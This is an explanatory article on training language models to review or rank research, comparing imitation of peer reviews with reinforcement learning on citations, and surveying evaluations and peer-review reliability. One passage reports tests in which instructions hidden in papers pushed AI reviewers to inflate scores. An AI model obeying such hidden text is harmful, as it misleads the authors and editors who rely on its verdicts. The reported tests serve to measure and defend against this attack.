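# Training models to judge research: imitating peer reviewers or learning from community preferences

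## What does it mean to train a model to judge research?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, and it can write whole documents by repeating this step. Researchers have begun to train such models to assess scientific work by reviewing a paper, scoring it, or picking the more promising of two ideas. This training needs many judgements that someone is willing to treat as correct, and science has two large sources of them: peer review and citations. In peer review, a few experts read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Papers also cite the earlier work they draw on, and the number of citations a paper receives is a rough measure of its influence.

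Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast these two sources in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They write that earlier work typically uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case from reviewers. Their own method, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), rewards a model for agreeing with feedback from many researchers, mainly citations, to bring it closer to the preferences of a whole research community. They want the model to learn "scientific taste", their term for skill at recognising, and coming up with, ideas that could influence research for years.

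They favor learning from the community partly because researchers cite one another anyway, so nobody has to pay annotators. They also claim that individual preferences alone cannot reveal what a community prefers. Finally, they cite David Hume, who held that taste has a standard, set by what competent judges agree on. But Hume's view also supports learning from peer reviewers, since a panel of referees is a set of qualified judges too, and arguably a better qualified one than everybody who happens to cite a paper.

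The two approaches differ in whose opinion counts as correct (reviewers' or the research community's, as measured by citations) and in how the model learns from that opinion (fine-tuning or reinforcement learning). These two choices are independent.

### What the two records contain

Many computer-science conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview, and the fullest public records there come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes these records. Three to five reviewers usually read each submission. Each writes a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors, then scores the paper overall and on soundness, presentation and contribution, and rates their own confidence. The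 authors answer in a rebuttal, the reviewers may change their text and scores, and the record ends with a decision to accept or reject the paper.

Using these numbers as labels (the answers that training treats as correct) requires some care. In 2024 and 2025 reviewers could give an overall rating of only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and in 2026 the options became 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. *PaperScorer* (2026) counts three scales since 2020 and converts all ratings to percentiles before comparing them. Later scores also overwrite earlier ones on the public page, so a model trained on it normally learns the opinion a reviewer held after reading the rebuttal and the other reviews. The 2026 conference is an exception. ICLR (2026) reports that the organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, after an attacker released the identities of authors and reviewers in the middle of the discussion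 period and threats and attempts at collusion followed.

ICLR dominates this kind of training data because it leaves rejected papers in public view, and a model that never saw a rejected paper would have a poor chance of learning what one looks like. Three comparable conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and COLM, publish only accepted papers on OpenReview, according to *PaperScorer*. As a result, "expert judgement" in these datasets largely means the judgement of machine-learning researchers, and some of it is not purely theirs. ICLR ran two detectors of machine-written text over more than 75,000 reviews for 2026 and alerted the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, to reviews that both detectors flagged as entirely machine-generated.

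ICLR's 2026 guide gives reviewers four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is, meaning whether it brings new knowledge and enough value to the community. In answering the last question, a handful of community members forecast what the community will value. The third question is a check on correctness, which citation counts don't directly measure.

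A citation record contains much less information. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, stores for each work a list of the works it cites and a count of the works that cite it. It builds both by taking reference lists from databases such as Crossref and PubMed, or from the PDF if the work is open access, and matching each reference to a work it already holds. The match is highly reliable when the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier, and less reliable when it doesn't. OpenAlex's *Work object* also breaks the count down by year for the last ten years. The count comes with no reasons or sub-scores, and the researchers whose citations it adds up did not set out to grade the work.

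The two records also become available at different times. For its 2026 conference, ICLR took papers until 24 September 2025, released the reviews on 11 November and announced decisions on 22 January 2026, so a complete set of review labels existed four months after the deadline. Citations take years to accumulate, so a citation label for last year's papers is provisional. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) followed Italian publications from 2001 for up to eight years and concluded that two or three years give an acceptable measure in most fields, but not in mathematics. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) found that three years are too few for the large majority of publications and that ten seem sufficient. The estimates differ partly because the earlier study measured how soon a citation count becomes a fair guide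 to the eventual total, while the later one measured how long papers take to reach a set minimum number of citations.

### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an input together with the desired output, and adjusts the model so that this output becomes more probable. Let x be a paper and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the successive tokens (words or fragments of words) of a real review of it. Training lowers the loss

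L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the reviewer's actual next token, given the paper and the review up to that point. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30; one it was certain of adds nothing.

Every token carries the same weight in this sum. In a 600-token review, the overall rating may be a single token, while courteous phrasing takes up many more. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning how reviews sound. If the desired output is only a score, or the letter A or B, the sum has only one or two terms and SFT becomes ordinary classification.

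### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answer, and a rule or another model gives that answer a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely. RL requires a way to grade answers, but no example answers.

This partly explains why the two halves of the contrast so often come as a pair. A model can imitate a review because a review is text. A citation count comes with no reasoning, so a model that is meant to reason in words before it decides has nothing to copy, though its final choice is easy to mark right or wrong.

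Much of this work uses an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares the model's answers with one another instead.

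Tong and colleagues use GRPO to train Scientific Judge, a model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing, and names the one with more citations. For each pair the model samples eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its final letter matches the label and 0 if it does not. The advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

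Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is that answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group of eight.

If six of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. (The 0.43 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by eight, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning; dividing by seven would give slightly smaller advantages.) Each wrong answer's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as each correct one's, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If only two answers were correct, each would get +1.73 and each wrong answer would get −0.58.

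If a pair is so easy that all eight answers are right, or so hard that all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, regardless of how many answers were wrong.

In this form of GRPO, every token of an answer also receives the same advantage. A careful argument and a muddled one both get +0.58 if they end in the letter A. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training improves the reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to better verdicts.

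Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast or too far. One is clipping, in which GRPO divides the probability of a piece of text under the updated model by its probability under the version that wrote it, and gives no further credit once this ratio passes a set limit in the rewarded direction. Tong and colleagues set the limits at 0.80 and 1.25.

The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from when RL began. Training subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average, over text that the current model produces, of the logarithm of the current probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. If the current model gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference gave it 0.3, the logarithm is 0.69. With β at 0.03, the value for Scientific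 Judge, that token adds about 0.02 to the penalty. The model can therefore change a lot where doing so earns reward, but training slightly penalizes changes that earn none. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from another model, because the model being trained can find odd texts that the grading model overrates. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty in the older method as a guard against this.

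The reference is often itself the product of SFT, so the two methods are as often successive stages as they are rivals.

### Two choices and several tasks

All four combinations of method and label source exist. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that write reviews. One of them, OpenReviewer, is the expected combination of SFT and reviews: an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Another, ReviewRL, applies RL to ICLR papers with a reward that combines the quality of the review and the consistency of its rating. With citations as labels, Scientific Judge uses RL, while *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning to predict citation counts. The latter is not strictly SFT, because it trains only a small network on top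 of the language model that encodes the papers and leaves that model unchanged.

One of the two older examples that Tong and colleagues cite, CycleResearcher, combines imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). Its reviewer model, CycleReviewer, learns to reproduce human scores and then supplies the reward for a second model that writes papers, so Wu and colleagues list CycleResearcher under RL. Labels can also come from sources other than reviews and citations, such as the standing of the journal that published a paper or the outcome of an experiment that tests an idea.

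If a judge trained by RL on citations beats a model fine-tuned on reviews, the gain could come from the training method or from the labels. Telling which requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed.

"Judging research" can mean at least three tasks. A reviewer model writes a review, normally from the full paper, and there is no single correct text to compare it with. A score predictor returns one number, which researchers can check against the reviewers' average or a citation rate. A pairwise judge picks one of two papers or ideas, often from titles and abstracts alone, and random guessing would be right half the time. Hoepner and colleagues trained models for the second and third tasks. For pairs, their network gives each paper a number and converts the difference between the two numbers into a probability that the first paper ranks higher. A tournament of these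 comparisons then orders a whole list. They did not train a model to write reviews because, they argue, written reviews help authors but make it hard to tell which of two systems produces more valuable research.

That last need is the main reason for the recent interest. AI systems now produce research ideas and papers faster than people can assess them. Hoepner and colleagues note that because expert evaluation is costly, experts assess only a subset of what these systems generate, often one picked by another language model. Human reviewing was already under strain. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and gathered 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, an average of more than four each. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR asks newcomers brought to the field by AI tools to respect the volunteers' time.

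Training a model to propose ideas requires far more verdicts still. Tong and colleagues use 4,000 starting papers, with eight candidate ideas for each, and compare every pair of ideas for the same paper. A single pass takes 112,000 comparisons, well above the total number of reviews at ICLR 2026.

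## How does a model learn to review by imitating reviewers?

Training a model to imitate reviewers assumes that good judgement is what a qualified reader of the full paper would write, with reasons, at the time of the decision. This assumption is attractive because such a reader has seen the proofs and experiments, and the reasons let an author or editor check the verdict. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) evaluate generated reviews by their similarity to human ones, but they warn that this may not always be an accurate measure of quality, because few people check how good human reviews are.

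### OpenReviewer: copying one review at a time

Idahl and Ahmadi collected 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, from 2022 onwards. They downloaded the earliest available version of each paper, because authors often fix what the reviewers complained about, and a model trained on the corrected paper would learn to criticise faults that are no longer there. They converted the PDFs to text, including equations and tables, dropped the appendices, and removed the longest and shortest papers and reviews. Finally, they kept only reviews whose writers had rated themselves roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain" or higher, which left 79,000 reviews.

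They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in three passes over these reviews. The input is a set of reviewing guidelines, the conference's review form and the full text of the paper, and the target output is one real review. A paper with four reviews can therefore appear four times, each time with a different target. The model learns what reviewers tend to write about such a paper, including how much they differ.

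The test used 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 that the model had not seen. On a scale from 1 to 10, OpenReviewer's recommendations differed from the human reviewers' average by a mean of 0.96 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that received the same instructions but no training on reviews, was 2.34 points away.

Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o's leniency. Its average recommendation was 7.7, while the human reviewers and OpenReviewer both averaged 5.4. Since nearly all of GPT-4o's errors are in the same direction, subtracting 2.3 from each of its scores would cut its average error to roughly 1 point, about the same as OpenReviewer's. For scores alone, this subtraction would have achieved much of the improvement that took 34 hours of training on 64 graphics processors.

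### CycleReviewer: copying a panel

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) needed a reviewer model to grade the papers that another of their models wrote. They fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, on Review-5k, a dataset they built from 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with over 16,000 reviewer comments.

CycleReviewer imitates a whole review panel. It reads a paper and writes several reviews, each with strengths, weaknesses and scores, starting with the harshest reviewer and ending with the kindest. Weng and colleagues chose this order to keep the reviews diverse. The model writes each review with the earlier ones in its context, and without something like this ordering it could easily repeat the same middling opinion. A simulated senior reviewer then summarizes the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The paper's final score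 is the average of the simulated reviewers' overall scores.

Nobody knows a paper's true score, so the evaluation needs a substitute. Weng and colleagues picked one human reviewer at random for each paper and treated the average of the others as the truth. The human's score was off by 1.16 points on average (the mean absolute error) and CycleReviewer's by 0.92. That is a 21% reduction, smaller than the 26.89% the paper reports. Comparing the human's 1.16 with 0.87, the model's error against the average of all the reviewers, gives 25%, which is closer to the reported figure. That comparison favors the model, because an average of more reviewers' scores is less noisy.

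Even the 21% needs careful interpretation, because an averaged score avoids the extremes that a single reviewer can reach. Single experts did slightly better than CycleReviewer at deciding whether to accept or reject a paper, with 75.4% correct against 74.2%. The prompted models in the same test, including GPT-4o, were correct between 45% and 53% of the time.

### DeepReviewer: copying edited reviews

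A review records a reviewer's conclusions and leaves out most of the thinking that led to them. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing steps. They gathered 18,976 submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025, turned 13,378 of them into training examples, and used these to fine-tune Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. Each example goes from the paper to the verdict in three stages.

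1. **Novelty check.** Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, writes three research questions about the paper, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking analyses its motivation, ideas and experiments. A smaller Qwen model turns the questions into search terms. A search returns about 60 related papers, a ranking model keeps the best ten, and a further model writes a report on how the submission compares with them.
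2. **Multi-perspective review.** Qwen takes each human review together with the authors' reply and rewrites it, turning criticisms into concrete technical suggestions.
3. **Reliability check.** Gemini looks for evidence in the paper for each comment, covering the method and the experiments, and assigns a confidence level. Qwen then combines the original summary by the senior reviewer, the reviewers' comments and the results of this check into a new summary.

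Qwen also checked the finished examples and discarded any that were incomplete or contradicted themselves. The ratings still come from human reviewers, but other language models wrote or rewrote most of the text around them. DeepReviewer therefore imitates reviews that Qwen and Gemini edited, which slightly changes the assumption about the qualified reader.

The rewriting also brings in information from after the submission. If a reviewer asks for a missing comparison and the authors run it for their rebuttal, the rewritten review may recommend that exact experiment in detail the reviewer never had. DeepReviewer sees only the paper when it reviews, so it is partly trained to guess what the authors would later say. Zhu and colleagues also use a paper's source files from the preprint server arXiv when these exist, and the authors may have revised those files since the review. OpenReviewer guards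 against this problem by using only the earliest version.

Other projects edit their examples too. *AutoRev* (Chitale, Shetye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on reviews that GPT-4 had merged from several human ones, and scored the results by their overlap in wording and meaning with other GPT-4-merged reviews. Its reported improvement of 58.72% over earlier systems therefore measures how much better it matches GPT-4's merged reviews.

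A user can run DeepReviewer with or without the intermediate stages. The short mode produces only the final review, in about 3,000 tokens, while the full chain uses about 14,500 tokens and includes a live literature search. On ICLR 2024 papers, switching from the short mode to the full chain raised the Spearman correlation with the reviewers' ratings only slightly, from 0.326 to 0.355. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree.

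### How good are the scores?

Zhu and colleagues tested DeepReviewer on 1,286 papers outside its training set. The last column below shows the result of a rule that doesn't require reading the papers.

| Measure | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Rule without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the rating | 1.31 | 1.34 | about 1.4 (always guess the average) |
| Spearman correlation | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 (random order) |
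| Pairwise accuracy | 62% | 64% | 50% (toss a coin) |
| Correct accept/reject decisions | 64.1% | 68.8% | 56.3% and 68.9% (always reject) |

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the reviewers' average. Giving every paper the average rating would produce an error equal to the variance of the papers' ratings. Idahl and Ahmadi report a standard deviation of 1.2 for human ratings in their test set, which covers similar papers. The variance is therefore about 1.44, or between 1.32 and 1.56 allowing for rounding. DeepReviewer's rating error is at best slightly lower than that of a constant guess.

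OpenReviewer fares no better by this standard. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, always answering 5.4 gives an average absolute error of about 0.96, the same as OpenReviewer's. (If the 1.2 describes individual reviewers' scores, the papers' averages vary less and the constant guess does better still.)

Yet DeepReviewer's rankings clearly carry information, and the reason both things can be true is instructive. For a model whose ratings are neither too high nor too low on average,

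MSE = σₘ² + σₕ² − 2rσₘσₕ

where σₘ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the model's and the humans' ratings and r is the correlation between them. If the model spreads its ratings exactly as widely as the humans do, this becomes 2σₕ²(1 − r), which beats the constant guess only when r is above 0.5. A model with a correlation of 0.4 would do best by hedging, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 × 1.2, or about 0.5. Its error would then be about 1.21.

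DeepReviewer hedges less than that. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) ran a compressed version of it on 24 papers and found that its scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 between papers. By copying reviewers, it has learned to give 3s and 8s about as readily as they do, but it isn't accurate enough to give them to the right papers. That may suit an author who wants a realistic preview of the reviews, but it makes the model worse at predicting the average rating.

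DeepReviewer's ranking results look better when compared with human performance. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) found that a single reviewer at ICLR 2025 reaches a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers, not far above DeepReviewer's 0.40. For 2024, DeepReviewer's accept/reject decisions were eight percentage points more accurate than rejecting every paper. For 2025, when fewer of the test papers were accepted, rejecting every paper was just as accurate.

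Zhu and colleagues also compared the written reviews. On ICLR 2024 papers, DeepReviewer won 88% of comparisons with a reviewing system built on OpenAI's o1 and 80% of those with one built on DeepSeek-R1. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was hardly neutral, because it had written parts of DeepReviewer's training data. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless take it as a sign of objectivity that Gemini preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to its own.

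DeepReviewer's wins also vary by criterion. Against the o1 system, it won 90% of comparisons on constructive value but only 25% on technical accuracy, where it lost 12% and tied the rest. These results are stronger evidence that DeepReviewer writes fuller and more helpful-sounding reviews than that it is right more often.

### What copying teaches

To see what imitation adds, one should compare systems built on the same underlying model. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) come close to this in *ProReviewer*. They retrained the CycleReviewer and DeepReview methods on Qwen3-8B with one set of ICLR 2025 papers, and compared them with three systems that only prompt Qwen3-8B. One measure was how closely a system's ratings matched the reviewers' average, with 1 for a perfect match. Language models also graded the text of the reviews, including its technical depth, from 0 to 1.

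Prompting gave a rating match of 0.63 to 0.68, and imitation raised it to 0.84 or 0.85. Technical depth barely changed, scoring 0.21 to 0.28 with prompting and 0.21 and 0.23 with imitation. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the prompted reviews were shallower, imitation raised depth from between 0.13 and 0.19 to 0.26. But a prompted Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached a depth of 0.42 to 0.45 with no training on reviews.

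This fits the conclusion of Wu and colleagues' survey that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure. The model learns to fill in the form, adopt a critical tone, spread its scores as reviewers do, and raise the complaints they usually raise. Prompted models complain about different things than people do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested twelve of them and found that they raise clarity problems 14 to 20 percentage points less often than human reviewers and complain more about reproducibility. Their reviews are also two to three times as long.

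Some of these lessons have become less useful since 2024. Most of the twelve models overrate papers, by up to 2.43 points, but GPT-5.4 rates them lower than human reviewers do. Leniency can also be corrected without training. Huang and Zhou asked GPT-4o-mini to rate all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions from their abstracts. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, the model gave only 0.5% a score below 6. Moving the cutoff for rejection so that the model rejected as many papers as the reviewers did raised its agreement with them from 0.004 to 0.112, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is still low, so the model also ranked the papers poorly.

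Imitation may also make a model harder to manipulate. Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in papers telling the reviewer to be favourable. DeepReviewer's average rating rose from 5.38 to 5.69, while that of a prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 4.23 to 8.49. They credit DeepReviewer's staged reasoning. Plain fine-tuning could have a similar effect, since a model trained on thousands of papers followed by sober reviews has learned to review the text of a paper, including any instructions in it. Some newer models also resist these attacks without this training. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hidden text lifted 65 to 76% of low-scoring papers over the acceptance threshold for GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini models, but the GPT-5 family was much more resistant.

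Imitating reviewers does not necessarily teach a model to find the error in a paper. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The gain in the second experiment disappears once one accounts for the extra training data." The model predicts each word given the reviewer's earlier words, so it has to anticipate the flaw only at the few words that first point to it. By "once one accounts for", the reviewer has already found the flaw, and the model can predict the rest mostly from grammar and context. A model that never spots such flaws will predict a few words badly but can still predict the rest of the review well.

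When such a model writes by itself, it has to generate those first words too. The most likely way to begin a criticism is with a complaint that fits many papers, such as too few baselines, limited novelty or unclear notation. These complaints are often true, so the model can predict them well without checking the paper, and a correct one is weak evidence that it checked anything.

Review text is also a weaker guide to the decision than review scores. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), models predicted ICLR decisions correctly 87% of the time on average from the reviewers' ratings alone, but only 72 to 74% of the time from the review text. The paper attributes this gap to reviewers' politeness, which a model trained to imitate reviews also learns.

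### Do reviewer models find errors?

Since 2025 several groups have tested this directly by planting errors in real papers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to edit papers so that their results no longer supported their claims, leaving the rest intact. One edit lowered a reported score from 0.907 to 0.807 but kept the conclusion that depended on it. Another added a claim of a 7% gain that no experiment supported. They also made harmless edits, such as switching from American to British spelling, to see how much the reviews would change anyway.

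They then compared automatic reviews of the original and damaged papers. On average, a competent reviewer should be more negative about the damaged version, say more about soundness and score it lower. This test is fairly forgiving because the reviewer doesn't have to name the planted flaw. Even so, the broken logic had no significant effect across a range of automatic reviewers.

Fang and colleagues ran a stricter test on 115 of these damaged papers, requiring the review to mention the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. The retrained Qwen3-8B versions of CycleReviewer and DeepReview found 2% and 5% of the errors, while three systems that prompt the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model found between 15% and 21%. DeepReview's training examples include a stage for checking evidence, but learning to write text that looks like verification evidently did not teach the model to verify much.

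The widest gap appears in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to insert 357 errors into recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general inconsistencies, each in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A mathematical error might be a flipped sign in a minor term (subtle) or an equation whose units cannot match (blatant). Each altered copy contained one error of each type. Three language models from different companies then voted on whether a review had caught each error.

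| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer (8B, fine-tuned on reviews) | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
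| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |

OpenReviewer's percentages correspond to finding two of 177 errors and three of 180. It did no better in machine learning, the field it was trained on, and it missed nearly all the blatant errors too. A second open model, with 14 billion parameters, found under 3% of the errors in each field. OpenReviewer received only the first 15 pages of each paper, but half the machine-learning papers had nine pages or fewer, so the page limit can't explain much of its poor result.

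On clean copies of the papers, the small models had the highest shares of false alarms of all the systems, so they were not simply being cautious. GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt made 69 objections to the clean machine-learning papers, nine of them clearly false according to the checks.

Planted errors are an artificial test, and the results can mislead if the errors are too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but general-purpose models caught them so readily that the test was useless. The researchers had to make it harder by also deleting important information. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that a system with web access could find the errors by comparing the altered paper with the original. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out novelty, significance and the adequacy of the experiments, which make up much of a real review. They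 also had a person check the voting on only one paper.

A more serious objection is that these comparisons are between small models and very large ones. OpenReviewer has eight billion parameters and dates from 2024, and a frontier model of 2026 would probably beat it at most things. But in the results of Fang and colleagues, two other systems built on the same Qwen3-8B and the same set of papers found 17% and 27% of the planted errors, compared with 2% and 5% for imitating reviews. Both systems add reinforcement learning. The better one, ProReviewer, also learns from a different kind of example, records of a larger model working through a paper section by section, noting claims and checking them later. So an eight-billion-parameter model can find considerably more errors than it does when trained to imitate reviews.

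None of these experiments fine-tunes a frontier model on human reviews. Doing so might improve the model's scores while preserving its ability to find errors, or it might train the model to stop looking for them. The experiments also don't show how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught. If reviewers miss most of them too, a model that misses them is imitating reviewers fairly accurately.

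## How reliable is the reviewers' judgement that imitation copies?

A model that imitates reviewers learns their errors along with their insight. One way to gauge how much error there is would be to have a second set of reviewers judge the same papers and see how often the verdicts differ. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done this twice.

### Two committees for the same papers

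Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both independently judge about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, also chosen at random. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, this time without telling the committees that a second copy of the paper existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

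| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Disagreement on a quarter of the papers is substantial, because committees reject most papers and so agree on many rejections by chance alone. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, so about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS repeated its review process with different reviewers. From the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again. That range is too wide to establish the figure on its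 own, but the 2021 result is also very close to half.

The 2021 split rate also slightly understates how often the two committees disagreed. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Huang (2026) leaves these out in *The Review Lottery* and gets 26.6%. However, some authors replied fully only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have made the committees disagree more often.

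Committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on such choices to find exceptional work.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the split papers why the decisions had differed. In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So human reviewers overlook serious errors, although the experiment doesn't show how often.

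### Agreement between individual reviewers

A committee combines several opinions, while a reviewer model usually learns from individual reviews, which agree less. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Some of these studies measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

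The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Individual reviewers in the meta-analysis averaged 0.17, which means their agreement achieved only 17% of the possible improvement over chance. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports just 0.03 to 0.05 for its own panels of management researchers. It also quotes the 0.17, but as a different statistic, Fleiss' kappa.

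Most of the studies instead reported reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than disagreement between reviewers. The average was 0.34, or 0.23 when larger studies count for more. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies report less agreement, and they suspect that small studies are published mainly when they show high agreement. The true figure may therefore be below 0.34.

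Grant reviewing is no more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23, though it mentions two studies that found more agreement. Choosing reviewers differently might not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they tested, which included reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

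The newest conference data show the same pattern. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviews on a scale with steps of two points. The two reviewers gave the same score in 34% of pairs and differed by four points or more in 20%. Small differences matter because many papers are near the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) used a simple model of ICLR 2026 that accepts the papers with the highest average scores, and found that about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step.

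Huang estimated from public scores that two committees would disagree 20 to 25% of the time at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per committee, it gave 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably somewhat low.

Some researchers, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, regard low agreement as healthy because it may show that a panel represents a wide range of opinions about what makes research valuable. If so, it makes more sense to combine reviewers' judgements than to look for the one reviewer who is right.

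### Why noisy scores can still train a good model

Suppose that reviewer j gives paper i the score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the paper's quality and eᵢⱼ is noise that differs from reviewer to reviewer and averages zero. The noise includes the reviewer's mood, severity and personal interests.

Now train a model to predict these scores from the text of the paper by minimising the squared error. If the model predicts f for a paper, its expected error is

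E[(s − f)²] = Var(s) + (E[s] − f)²

The first term is the reviewers' disagreement, which the model cannot change. The second is smallest when f equals E[s], the average score reviewers would give. For a paper with scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, the total squared error is 13 if the model predicts the average, 5.5, and 14 if it predicts 5 or 6.

Training on one review at a time has the same target. A paper's text doesn't show whether its reviewer was in a bad mood, so a model that has enough examples and doesn't memorise them can't learn to predict that. Over thousands of papers, harsh and generous reviews of similar work largely cancel out.

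Models that write reviews also copy how much reviewers differ, so a single generated review can be as erratic as a human one. A user who wants the average score must generate several reviews and average their scores, or average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the benefit of averaging. If one reviewer has reliability ρ, the average of k reviewers has reliability

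ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

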